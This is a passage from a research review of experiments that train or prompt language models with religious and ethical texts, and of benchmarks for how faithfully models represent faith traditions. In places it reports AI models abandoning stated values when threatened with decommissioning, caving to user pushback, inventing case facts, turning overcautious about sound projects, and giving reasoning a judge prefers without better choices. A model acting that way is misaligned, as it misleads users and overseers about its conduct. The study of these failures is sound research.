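| Creed with added self-description | 63.7 | 63.4 | 54.1 | 60.4 |
| Creed's tone, no religion or identity | 74.4 | 74.1 | 76.9 | 75.1 |

The creed's advantage over plain rules didn't depend on its religion. In the first three rows, the creed beat plain rules on all three models, though not significantly on Qwen. Those rows alone would modestly support religious language, but in the last row, where Zhang removed the faith and the identity claims, refusals rose by another 12 points on average. Adding more self-description didn't help.

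Zhang acknowledges that the last version is also more direct and concise. Its success may come from that, or from giving reasons about the danger instead of about the model's own character. Zhang also argues that this version does not simply refuse too much, because its scores on tests of general knowledge hardly changed. But those tests are multiple-choice, which gives a model little chance to refuse, and a model that refused every request would score 100 on HarmBench. On Gemma, a few of the responses counted as refusals were muddled requests for more information.

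Because the faith is invented, the models' pretraining data contained nothing about Saint Lumina. The experiment therefore also can't test Hwang's argument for Christian language, which depends on the huge amount of Christian text that models are pretrained on.

### Training on Christian judgments

Hwang's institute, ICMI, has tested the idea with a real religion, but by having a judge reward Christian reasoning, without training on Christian texts. It uses its own test, VirtueBench, which *JaleesBench* (2026) describes as placing a model in a first-person situation and asking what it does when tempted, with five kinds of temptation drawn from theology. The situations are based on the four cardinal virtues, so a model might, for example, have to choose between a courageous option and a safer one.

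In each training run, the model (Qwen3.5-27B) answered 150 prompts four times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the reasoning from 0 to 5, and training then made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The experiment had three versions, each with a single scoring question: whether the reasoning reflected the moral depth of Christian tradition, whether it reflected how a devout Christian would think, or whether it showed the *imitatio Christi*, the imitation of Christ. ICMI trained five models with each question and tested them on 450 new scenarios from one variant of VirtueBench.

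The question about moral depth raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points on average, or about 20 scenarios out of 450, and all five runs gained between 4.0 and 4.9 points. The other two questions each raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, but much less reliably. With the question about the imitation of Christ, one run gained 7.75 points and another lost 2, so the average gain could easily be due to chance.

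In the run that lost 2 points, Claude, the judge, still scored the model's reasoning about a quarter of a point higher than before, much as in the successful runs. The model learned to reason in a way that Claude found more Christlike, but its choices did not improve, so reading a model's explanations may not show whether its choices have improved.

ICMI's summary lists no secular question for comparison. A question that doesn't mention Christianity, such as "Does this reasoning reflect moral depth?", might have worked just as well. Hwang says in *Tim Hwang on The Pope's Encyclical, Aquinas on AI Cognition, VirtueBench* that he wants results as good as or better than secular ones, so his own standard requires this comparison. A test written by someone else would also help, because the same institute chose both the idea of virtue used in training and the one used in testing, and Claude's own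 understanding of Christianity determined the scores.

### Text placed in the prompt

ICMI's psalm experiment changed only the prompt. Hwang took the idea from a biblical instruction to keep a psalm on one's lips. He says that with only psalms added to the context window, VirtueBench scores rose by a statistically significant amount.

The gain may arise because a psalm before a moral dilemma suggests that the person asking is religious and wants a virtuous answer. Models are often good at picking up such hints. ICMI could test this with other texts of the same length, such as a Homeric hymn, and with a plain instruction to be brave and honest. It could also compare Psalm 15 with Psalm 137. Psalm 15 describes a person who tells the truth, keeps promises even when it hurts them and takes no bribes, while Psalm 137 ends by blessing whoever kills Babylon's infants. If Psalm 137 raised scores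 as much as Psalm 15, the psalms' moral content would not be the reason.

Hwang also describes showing some models a picture of the Annunciation, when an angel tells Mary she will bear Jesus. Their written reasoning then included references to following Mary's example. The picture clearly affected the reasoning, but a model can mention Mary and still make the same choice it would have made without the picture.

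Anthropic's experimental tool for reminding Claude of its commitments probably works in a similar way, by adding text to the model's context during a task, though the timing differs. After a model has worked on a piece of software for hours, its original instructions may be far back in its context, so a well-timed reminder could have more effect than a longer text at the start. The natural control is a tool that interrupts Claude just as often with neutral text, because the pause alone might make it reconsider.

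Testing texts in a prompt takes little compute, so a curator could try hundreds of passages before training on any of them. But a passage that works in a prompt may do little in continued pretraining. A model tends to use a text at the start of a conversation as a clue about how to respond, while in continued pretraining it only learns to predict the text.

### Stories about well-behaved AI

Instead of religious texts, a developer could add other material to the training data, such as fiction about AI systems that behave well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights and varied the amount of text about AI in the training data. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent.

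This is a far larger change than anyone has reported for scripture, although the tests differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. These documents have an obvious advantage because they describe an AI in the kind of situation the tests cover. A model trained on the story of Joseph refusing Potiphar's wife has to generalize instead, from that story to a program with access to a company's accounts.

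A curator could write new stories in which an AI faces such a situation and acts as a rabbi or a Confucian teacher would advise. These stories might be more effective than the original texts, but they would be modern compositions, and the curator should label them that way in the corpus.

### Facts in place of ethics

In *Teach reality, not ethics*, Northen and Wang (2026) propose training models on facts. They wanted models to protect ecosystems even when a user pushes them not to. In earlier work, they found that models express concern for nature but often abandon it under pressure, for example when someone threatens to shut them down.

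Their corpus explains how people depend on living systems for things like pollination and clean water, and what is lost when something is irreversibly destroyed before anyone knows its value. It also argues that AI depends on nature, because biology is a source of solutions to problems in materials, energy and algorithms. An AI model rewrote 934 cases from research papers as prose about decisions. The corpus came to 11.97 million tokens, including ordinary text mixed in to protect the models' existing abilities, and training took only hours.

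In the main test, a model has to meet a quota from two sources, one of which does damage. Llama-3.3-70B made 70 harmful decisions out of 300 before training, all at the two highest levels of pressure, and none afterwards. But on a multiple-choice test, the trained model still chose a harmful option in 64 percent of the irreversible cases at those two levels. Northen and Wang conclude that no single test is enough to measure the effect.

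They also gave an open-ended job to another trained model, a version of Qwen3.6-27B, and to the original. Each played a risk analyst who must approve or decline development proposals. In 27 of these, the project would do serious ecological damage that the proposal doesn't name. One mentions only spongy black ground that shakes underfoot, which the model has to recognize as peat. Without pressure, the original model declined 99 percent of these 27 proposals, while the trained model declined 74 percent and approved nearly all the rest with conditions. When the instructions threatened the models with decommissioning for missing a financing target, the original declined 16 percent and the trained model 72 percent. This is good evidence of a change in conduct, since the task looks nothing like the training text.

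The training also had drawbacks. The trained model invented facts about a case in about a quarter of its responses, compared with one in six for the original, and it was more often too cautious about sound projects. But the training didn't lead models to put nature above people. In a scenario where feeding hungry children required drawing on an ecologically damaging source, every trained model that Northen and Wang tested this way fed the children.

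#### The control corpus

Northen and Wang built a control corpus with the same number and length of documents, the same writing style and the same kind of reasoning. It contains no living things, and its decisions concern machinery, capital or reliability, never people's health or jobs.

A test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, used 40 scenarios in which the model should find an option that avoids harm to people, nature and the AI. The original model found one in 22 scenarios, the model trained on the ecological corpus in 33, and the model trained on the control in 17. Careful writing about decisions therefore did not help by itself, though the fall from 22 to 17 may well be chance.

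The religious experiments need this kind of comparison, but it covers only one small model, one test and one training run. The most impressive results came from the 70-billion-weight Llama and the risk analyst, and Northen and Wang did not train a control version of either.

#### The missing ethics

Despite the title, the main experiments do not train a model on ethical texts. "Ethics" refers to the environmental values that developers have presumably already taught these models, and which gave way under pressure. The experiments show that adding the factual corpus to such a model can help, but not that facts work better than moral teaching delivered in the same way.

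Religious texts could provide a fair comparison. Deuteronomy 20 forbids Israelite armies to cut down fruit trees during a siege, and the rabbis developed this into a general ban on needless waste. Researchers could train a model in the same way on a few million tokens of rabbinic discussions of this ban, along with Jain and Buddhist writing on harm to living things, and then run the same tests.

The factual corpus also reflects values. Northen and Wang chose which facts to include and removed material suggesting that nature is better off without people. The corpus also appeals to the model's self-interest by telling it that it depends on nature. A Jain might object that a model which spares a forest because forests are useful to AI has no reason to spare a forest that isn't useful.

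### The experiment nobody has done

None of these studies compares a corpus from many traditions with both a corpus from a single tradition and a matched control. Such an experiment would involve training at least five versions of one open model.

| Version | Training text | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | None | The starting point |
| Cross-tradition | 20 million tokens from eight traditions, with commentary | The effect of the whole corpus |
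| Single-tradition | 20 million tokens from one of the eight | Whether variety adds anything |
| Style-matched control | 20 million tokens of old translations on practical subjects | The effect of archaic style and extra training |
| Plain-language | The cross-tradition rulings and reasons, rewritten in modern English | Whether the old style helps or gets in the way |

The researchers should train the single-tradition version more than once, using a different tradition each time. Otherwise, if a Buddhist corpus did better than the mixture, nobody could tell whether the reason was Buddhism or the lack of variety.

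The control corpus takes the most work. Its texts should be old, translated and authoritative in tone, and should include commands and disputes between experts, as scripture and its commentaries do. Strabo's geography, Roman farming manuals and Sanskrit works on astronomy are good candidates. Maimonides' rules for calculating the new moon would be especially useful, because he reasons about as closely there as he does about charity. Ancient authors often moralize while discussing other subjects, as Pliny the Elder does when he complains about luxury in his descriptions of gemstones, so readers would have to cut such passages. The researchers could check the match by testing whether software can tell the two corpora apart using only very common words, such as "unto" and "the".

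A version trained with only an instruction and no texts would also be a useful comparison. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes a control of this kind. One model learned to critique and revise its answers using a ten-article constitution about virtue. Another had only short directions such as "Do what a virtuous person would do", so it had to rely on whatever idea of virtue it already had. If a short direction works as well as 20 million tokens of scripture, building the corpus isn't worth the effort for this purpose.

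All the versions should then go through the same ordinary fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers should test them before and after, because a change that disappears during fine-tuning would be of little use to a developer.

#### Opinion and conduct

The tests should cover both what the models say about moral questions and what they do when carrying out a task. *Virtue Semantics* used several methods to measure how highly Llama-3, Gemini and GPT-4 rank different virtues, and found at least some inconsistency in each model. A model's answer to a single question about honesty is therefore weak evidence of how it will act.

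A test of conduct could put the model in charge of loan applications, with instructions that reward it for the number of loans it closes. One applicant has plainly misread the interest rate, and the researchers record whether the model corrects him. In a separate conversation, they ask the model what a lender should do in such a case. Most models will probably answer correctly, so the more interesting result is how often they also correct the applicant.

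The test scenarios should use modern English and no religious vocabulary, so that a model can't succeed by recognizing the style of its training text. People who had no part in building the corpus should write them. The researchers should publish their predictions in advance, as Northen and Wang did for the risk analyst. They should also count refusals of harmless requests, invented citations and claims to be human, because earlier experiments of this kind either produced each of these problems or left it unclear whether they had.

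The number of scenarios depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. For two versions that each behave well about half the time, a standard rule puts the number needed for each at

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the rate of good behavior and d is the difference. This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, it comes to 1,600 scenarios, though giving every version the same scenarios would reduce that somewhat.

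Repeating the training matters just as much. ICMI's results with the imitation of Christ varied so much between runs that estimating the average gain to within one point would take about 50 runs, while the question about moral depth would need only one. The researchers could begin with five runs of each version and add more where the results vary widely.

If the cross-tradition version and the control improve by the same amount, the cause is style or extra training, and the curator can leave out the scripture. If the cross-tradition and single-tradition versions both beat the control but tie with each other, the gain comes from moral writing rather than variety, and a curator would need another reason to include many traditions, such as fairness to users. If the models' opinions change but their conduct doesn't, they have learned to talk as the traditions do. That would be useful in a model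 that teaches people about religion, but it would not make a model a more honest lender.

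## Testing whether a model represents a tradition faithfully

A model can learn to use the language of ethical and religious traditions and still be wrong about what they teach. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she has to forgive her brother, who took money from their father's estate and has never apologized. The answer could misrepresent her tradition in four ways.

| Failure | How it shows in the answer | Test |
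|---|---|---|
| Omission | It suggests a therapist and a mediator, and nothing from any religion | Ask everyday questions that don't mention religion, and count the answers that do |
| Flattening into generic spirituality | She says she is Jewish, and it tells her that Judaism values letting go | Ask members of the tradition whether the answer could have come from anyone |
| Favoring one tradition | It describes Christian forgiveness warmly and the Jewish rules as harsh | Swap the traditions in the question and compare the answers |
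| False attribution | It quotes a Talmudic saying that does not exist | Look up every quotation |

The flattened answer leaves out Maimonides' requirement that the wrongdoer ask for forgiveness, up to three times if the injured person refuses. A rabbi would probably mention this first, since this brother hasn't asked.

A model can fail in these ways even if its corpus avoided the five kinds of loss that excerpting causes. Fixing one failure may also make another worse. A model that never mentions religion can't misquote the Talmud, so training that reduces omission may increase false attribution.

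### Omission

Researchers at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities built the AllFaith benchmark to measure omission. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) asked 27 models 150 questions, such as "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" and "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?" Of these questions, 109 came from real conversations with ChatGPT and 41 came from religious sources, including 26 from Latter-day Saint sources.

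Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked each answer for religious ideas, practices or leaders. One passing mention earned the full score of 1. The mean was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports results by topic from a survey in which 1,125 US adults each rated ten questions on whether they would expect an answer to refer to religion. For questions about grief and loss, people expected religion in the answer 59 percent of the time, and models mentioned it 16 percent of the time. For ethics questions, the figures were 45 and 5 percent.

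The way Wingate and colleagues chose the questions makes the gap look larger than it would be on ordinary questions. They instructed the software that searched the ChatGPT conversations to keep a question only if a strong answer would probably need religion. They then cut a set of 343 questions to 150 by keeping those on which people and models differed most. The correlation across all 343 questions is more informative. It was 0.257, so models were only slightly more likely to mention religion where people expected it.

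The scoring is also open to question. One user regretted many mistakes from the past year and asked for advice. GPT-5.4 recommended listing the mistakes, apologizing and, in serious cases, seeing "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor." The paper presents this as an example of an answer with no religion, though a spiritual advisor is arguably a religious leader. The paper contradicts itself about where religion is missing. Its summary says models mention religion more readily on abstract questions than on practical ones like grief, but in its main results, grief has one of the higher rates of religious mentions, and meaning and purpose has one of the lower rates.

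One objection is that a grieving person may not want a chatbot to bring up God. The survey asked what people would expect in a conversation between two ordinary people, not what they want from software. One of the questions was "How old is the universe?", and GPT-5.4's answer of 13.8 billion years, with a list of the evidence, would satisfy many believers. *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions*, an article in the Pagan news outlet The Wild Hunt, adds that the study did not examine whether mentioning religion improves the advice.

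Wingate and colleagues accept that too much religion in a model's answers could feel like proselytizing. But they argue that leaving it out isn't neutral either, since models readily send people to a friend or a coach but rarely to a priest or an imam. Even nonreligious respondents thought religion moderately relevant to the questions. Wingate and colleagues want models to recognize when religion is relevant, and then offer it as one option or ask whether the user would like it.

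That is a sensible aim, but the benchmark can't measure it, because a model that told everybody to pray would get a perfect score. To test judgment as well as willingness, the list would also need questions that most people would prefer the model to answer without bringing in religion.

### Flattening

The Flourishing AI Christian benchmark comes from Gloo, the maker of the Christian-aligned model Kallm. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 807 questions about seven areas of life, including health, money, relationships and faith. Model judges scored the answers by two sets of criteria, one for general wellbeing and one for a Christian view of wellbeing based on the Nicene Creed. The average score fell from 78 out of 100 on the general criteria to 61 on the Christian ones. It fell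 from 79 to 48 on faith, but only from 80 to 75 on health.

In one question, a user is struggling to forgive a close friend. The typical answer recommends forgiveness for the sake of the user's own healing, along with journaling and therapy. This answer scores lower under the Christian criteria because it treats a duty as a way of coping. A higher-scoring answer cites the instruction in Ephesians to forgive others as God forgave you, and suggests prayer and perhaps talking to a pastor.

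The answers do differ, but the user never claimed to be a Christian. An answer that doesn't purport to describe Christianity can hardly flatten it. Much of the 31-point drop on faith may therefore be another measure of omission. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, tested 46 models for the evangelical network Évangile 21. The average ethics score rose from 2.3 to 3.9 out of 5 when the question included words such as "according to Christianity". Models can evidently draw on more Christian ethics than they include when the question doesn't mention Christianity. The shortfall that remains when the question does mention it is a better place to look for flattening.

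There are other reasons to be careful with Gloo's figures. The scores of 78 and 61 come from different marking schemes, and a Stoic or Buddhist scheme might have produced a similar drop. Human specialists reviewed the questions, but models playing Christian experts scored the answers. Skytland and colleagues also left out topics on which Christians widely disagree, such as the sacraments, so the test can't show whether a model blurs the differences between Catholic and Baptist teaching.

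Gloo also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Christian-aligned models, and when it announced the benchmark, it said that models it had trained on Christian material beat others by more than 30 points on faith. Gloo wrote the criteria and has not released the full set of questions and answers. Its models may well be better for Christian users, but a church choosing one should want to see results from an independent test.

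A more direct test would be to hide who an answer is supposed to represent and see whether experts can tell. The *Multi-model Interreligious Roleplay Archive* (2026), from ZeMKI, a research center at the University of Bremen, contains 960 answers to a religious question, written by four models playing six Christian and six Muslim theological characters. Theologians could try to match the answers to the characters. Guessing would be right one time in six within each religion, so if experts did little better, the models would have flattened the differences between the characters.

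### Favoring one tradition

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* tests for favoritism by reversing the question. A user says they have belonged to one religion all their life, feel drawn to another, and would like the model's thoughts. With 14 choices, including atheism and agnosticism, there are 14 × 13 = 182 such conversions, and the researchers put each one to 20 models. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). The measure of preference for religion r is

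Δ_r = J_r − L_r

where J_r is the average score when people want to join r, and L_r is the average when they want to leave it. If joining averages 5 and leaving averages 4, then Δ is +1 and the models favor that religion. A model that discouraged all conversions equally would score zero, and so would one that encouraged them all.

Averaged across models, Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism scored highest, while Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism scored lowest. But the models often disagreed. Buddhism's average was close to neutral because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored it strongly, while GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and two others disfavored it. Developers therefore need to test their own model rather than rely on an industry average.

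A model can have good reasons to treat religions differently. Some communities rarely accept converts, and it is useful to warn a would-be member about this. The commitment a religion demands and its effect on family life may also be relevant. But these facts don't obviously explain why models discouraged people from joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged members to leave. Members who leave may lose contact with their families, which is a reason for caution about both joining and leaving.

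The scoring here is more reliable than in the other benchmarks, because judging whether advice is encouraging doesn't require knowledge of theology. Six people scored a sample of 28 answers, and their consensus agreed closely with GPT-5.4's scores (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the six scorers belonged to the research group and knew the study was about bias.

### False attribution

Invented quotations are the easiest failure to check, at least for traditions with good digital texts. In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and two Islamic chatbots, Ansari AI and Fanar, write essays on 50 topics taken from Muslim scholars' blogs. Another model looked up the verses and hadiths the essays cited and marked each confirmed, partially confirmed, unverified or refuted. On use of sources, GPT-4o averaged 3.38 out of 5, Ansari AI 3.32 and Fanar 1.82.

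Those scores are out of date, but the four labels are still useful. Keeping "unverified" separate from "refuted" is particularly important because a genuine saying may come from a book that nobody has digitized. This will happen most often with small traditions, and a test that counted such sayings as fabricated would penalize a model for quoting them accurately.

Checking the wording of a quotation isn't quite enough, because a model could accurately quote the Mishnah's line about saving a life and then misrepresent it as an argument against the death penalty.

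### Advice to a believer

Believers also ask models what to do, and an answer may describe a religion accurately but still give advice that contradicts its teaching. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) contains 555 dilemmas in eight modules, seven for religious traditions and one for secular philosophy. Each dilemma has its own criteria, drawn from texts respected in that tradition. The Sunni module relies on a hadith collection by al-Nawawi, the Catholic one on the catechism and the Buddhist one on the Dhammapada.

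Five models answered every dilemma under three conditions: with no information about the user's religion, with one line identifying the user as a practicing member, and with a one-page guide to giving advice in that tradition. The user then pushed back, and the model answered again. Two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the conversations from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion in the tradition would endorse). The table gives the average scores after the pushback.

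| Module | Nothing about the user | One line | Guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhism | +0.49 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Secular philosophy | +0.48 | +0.58 | +0.84 |
| Taoism | +0.38 | +0.64 | +0.87 |
| Judaism | +0.17 | +0.45 | +0.77 |
| Eastern Christianity | +0.09 | +0.62 | +0.91 |
| Protestantism | +0.05 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| Roman Catholicism | −0.02 | +0.36 | +0.74 |
| Sunni Islam | −0.05 | +0.45 | +0.68 |

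Kadous and colleagues think the first column reflects a tendency to answer like a secular therapist, who treats choices as the client's own and guilt as something to relieve. This approach suits much Buddhist advice better than Islamic law. In one dilemma, a new employee has a weekly meeting that clashes with Friday congregational prayer. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, correctly described the prayer as an obligation but then wrote that "only you can decide" whether to postpone it. This is a clearer case of flattening than Gloo's example about forgiveness, because the model treated the prayer as a preference even after stating the rule.

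The pushback matters because a model may abandon a good answer. In one case, the user is a practicing Catholic who has to make medical decisions for a dying father, and the siblings favor assisted death. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had been told the user's religion, explained why the Church forbids assisted death and recommended palliative care and talking to a priest. When the user then asked it to set the faith aside, it did, and said that the father's own choice should carry very great weight. Its score fell from +1 to −1.

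This may not have been a failure, since the model did what the user asked. FaithfulBench scores advice against the tradition's texts rather than the user's current wishes, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the model served the user well. When models knew the user's religion and began with a correct answer, they retracted part of it 17 percent of the time. Simple insistence from the user weakened their answers the most. Models were most resistant when the user misquoted a teaching, which is somewhat encouraging about false attribution.

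The gains from the guide are less impressive than they look because the judges had the same guide, so a model that received it was working partly from the marking scheme. The third column shows that models can follow a page of instructions about a tradition, but not that they already understood the tradition.

Human review of the criteria was limited. Language models drafted the modules. The Sunni, Jewish and Catholic modules each had one reviewer, who read the guide and a sample of ten dilemmas. All three reviewers are among the paper's authors. Review of the other five modules was unfinished at publication. The team assigned the Buddhist and Taoist modules to Benjamin Olsen, a Byzantine-rite Catholic who has studied their sources. No human scored the conversations.

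### What the Protestant module leaves out

Protestants share a Bible but have no common authority on how to read it. The team first wrote 100 Protestant dilemmas with a single guide. With that guide, models averaged +0.79 on the Lutheran dilemmas and +0.32 on the Methodist ones. The test was mostly measuring which church the guide resembled, so the team dropped it.

The second attempt used 50 ordinary pastoral questions. A model answered each question seven times, once from the authoritative texts of each tradition (Lutheran, Reformed, Anglican, Baptist, Methodist, Pentecostal and Anabaptist). The practical advice was the same on 39 questions, differed in emphasis on 3 and differed in substance on 8. The module uses 36 of the 39. It leaves out one question on which all seven traditions were silent and two that reviewers thought were contested.

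The questions that dropped out were about topics such as the use of force, oaths, money and the household. Some Protestants consider these topics central to their faith. Mennonites, who are Anabaptists, have been imprisoned and exiled for refusing to fight or swear oaths. A model could advise a young Mennonite to enlist and still get a perfect score on this module, because the module has no questions about the use of force. Kadous and colleagues acknowledge that the score is an upper bound on how well a model serves any particular Protestant.

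The 78 percent may be too high, because models from one family wrote all seven sets of answers and also compared them. If models tend to understate the differences between traditions, their seven answers will agree more than those of seven pastors would. Asking pastors from each church to answer even 20 of the questions would show how much more.

### Who may judge

In 2025, an earlier edition of Graham and Noble's benchmark tested seven AI platforms on seven questions, including whether Jesus rose from the dead. G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark IF20 Presentation 1* (2026) reports that two platforms nudged users toward Christianity, two nudged them away, and three gave pluralist answers. Graham and Noble consider pluralism an unhelpful default on basic theological questions. A Muslim reader might think that setting out several views is the only fair reply, so whether an answer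 passes can depend on who judges it.

Adherents are the best judges of whether a model's answer describes their religion as people practice it, but they may not know the texts. Scholars know the texts and the range of permitted readings, though each usually belongs to a particular school of interpretation. The two groups can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a theologian will say that the Catholic Church forbids contraception, while many Catholics use it and consider themselves faithful. It helps to ask scholars whether the answer states the teaching correctly, and ordinary members whether it describes people like them.

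Models can judge many answers cheaply. FaithfulBench's judging cost about two cents a verdict, and its two judges came within half a point of each other 94 percent of the time. But two models can agree because they share a mistake, especially when the benchmark tests for a mistake that most models make. Different benchmarks also produce very different rankings. Qwen3-235B came last in FaithfulBench under all three conditions, while a "thinking" version of the same model had the highest Christian score in Gloo's test.

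Models are therefore safest as judges of simple matters, such as whether an answer mentions prayer, discourages a conversion or quotes a real verse. People from the tradition should judge whether an answer flattens it. Mushtaq and colleagues propose panels of three to five Islamic scholars who differ in legal school, region and specialty. Similar panels seem about right for other large traditions too.

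Averaging scores is a poor way to handle disagreement among adherents. If two Lutherans score an answer defending infant baptism 5 out of 5 and two Baptists score it 1, the average is 3, the same as for a vague answer that all four find mediocre. A majority vote would discard the dissent of a lone Mennonite on a panel of seven.

FaithfulBench's Jewish module refers users to their own rabbi on real disputes. That is often good advice, but a model that always did this would teach users nothing about those disputes. For a corpus meant to teach, it is better to keep the disputed questions and require each answer to say whose view it gives. Lutheran readers then judge whether the answer describes the Lutheran position correctly, and Baptist readers do the same for the Baptist position.

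### A test plan for a cross-tradition corpus

In a companion experiment to FaithfulBench, researchers trained Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, to give the same kind of advice without a guide that it had given with one. On AllFaith's questions, the share of answers with meaningful religious content rose from 1 to 30 percent. Training can evidently reduce omission, but the result doesn't show whether users welcomed the change or whether the new content was accurate. A test of a cross-tradition corpus should measure all four failures together.

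The plan below assumes a corpus of eight traditions. Its thresholds are examples, and researchers should publish their own before training begins.

1. **Questions.** Members of each tradition who have not worked on the corpus write 40 questions that name the tradition, ten of them on matters its members dispute. They also write 40 everyday questions that don't mention religion, half of which they would want answered with some reference to it. The people training the model don't see any of these.
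2. **Answers.** The researchers put the same questions to the model before training, after training on the corpus, and after training on a control corpus. They remove the labels and shuffle the answers.
3. **Readers.** Each tradition has six readers from at least three schools or institutions, including two who are neither clergy nor academics. Three of them read each answer to the questions that name their tradition. They mark it as recognizably their community's teaching, as something anyone might have written, or as wrong. On disputed matters, the readers come from the group whose view the answer claims to give.
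4. **Automatic checks.** Software looks up quotations, counts mentions of religion and scores advice on converting between each pair of traditions. Readers check a sample of its verdicts.

| Failure | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|
| Omission | Mentions rise by at least 15 percentage points where members want them, and by no more than 10 where they don't |
| Flattening | The share of recognizable answers rises by at least 15 points more than it does with the control corpus, and the share of wrong answers does not rise |
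| Favoring one tradition | No tradition's Δ moves more than 0.5 further from zero |
| False attribution | The share of refuted quotations does not rise |

The amount of reading is manageable. Forty questions for each of eight traditions, put to three versions of the model, produce 960 answers. Each answer is read three times, which makes 2,880 readings. At five minutes per reading, that is 240 hours, or five hours for each of the 48 readers.

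By the sample-size rule for the five-version training experiment, a test with 320 questions can detect a difference of about 11 points for all eight traditions together. For a single tradition, with 40 questions, it can reliably detect only differences of about 32 points or more. Using the same questions each time should lower both figures somewhat. If the Sikh readers' scores fall by 15 points while the overall average rises, the researchers should write more Sikh questions and test again before deciding that the model has passed.
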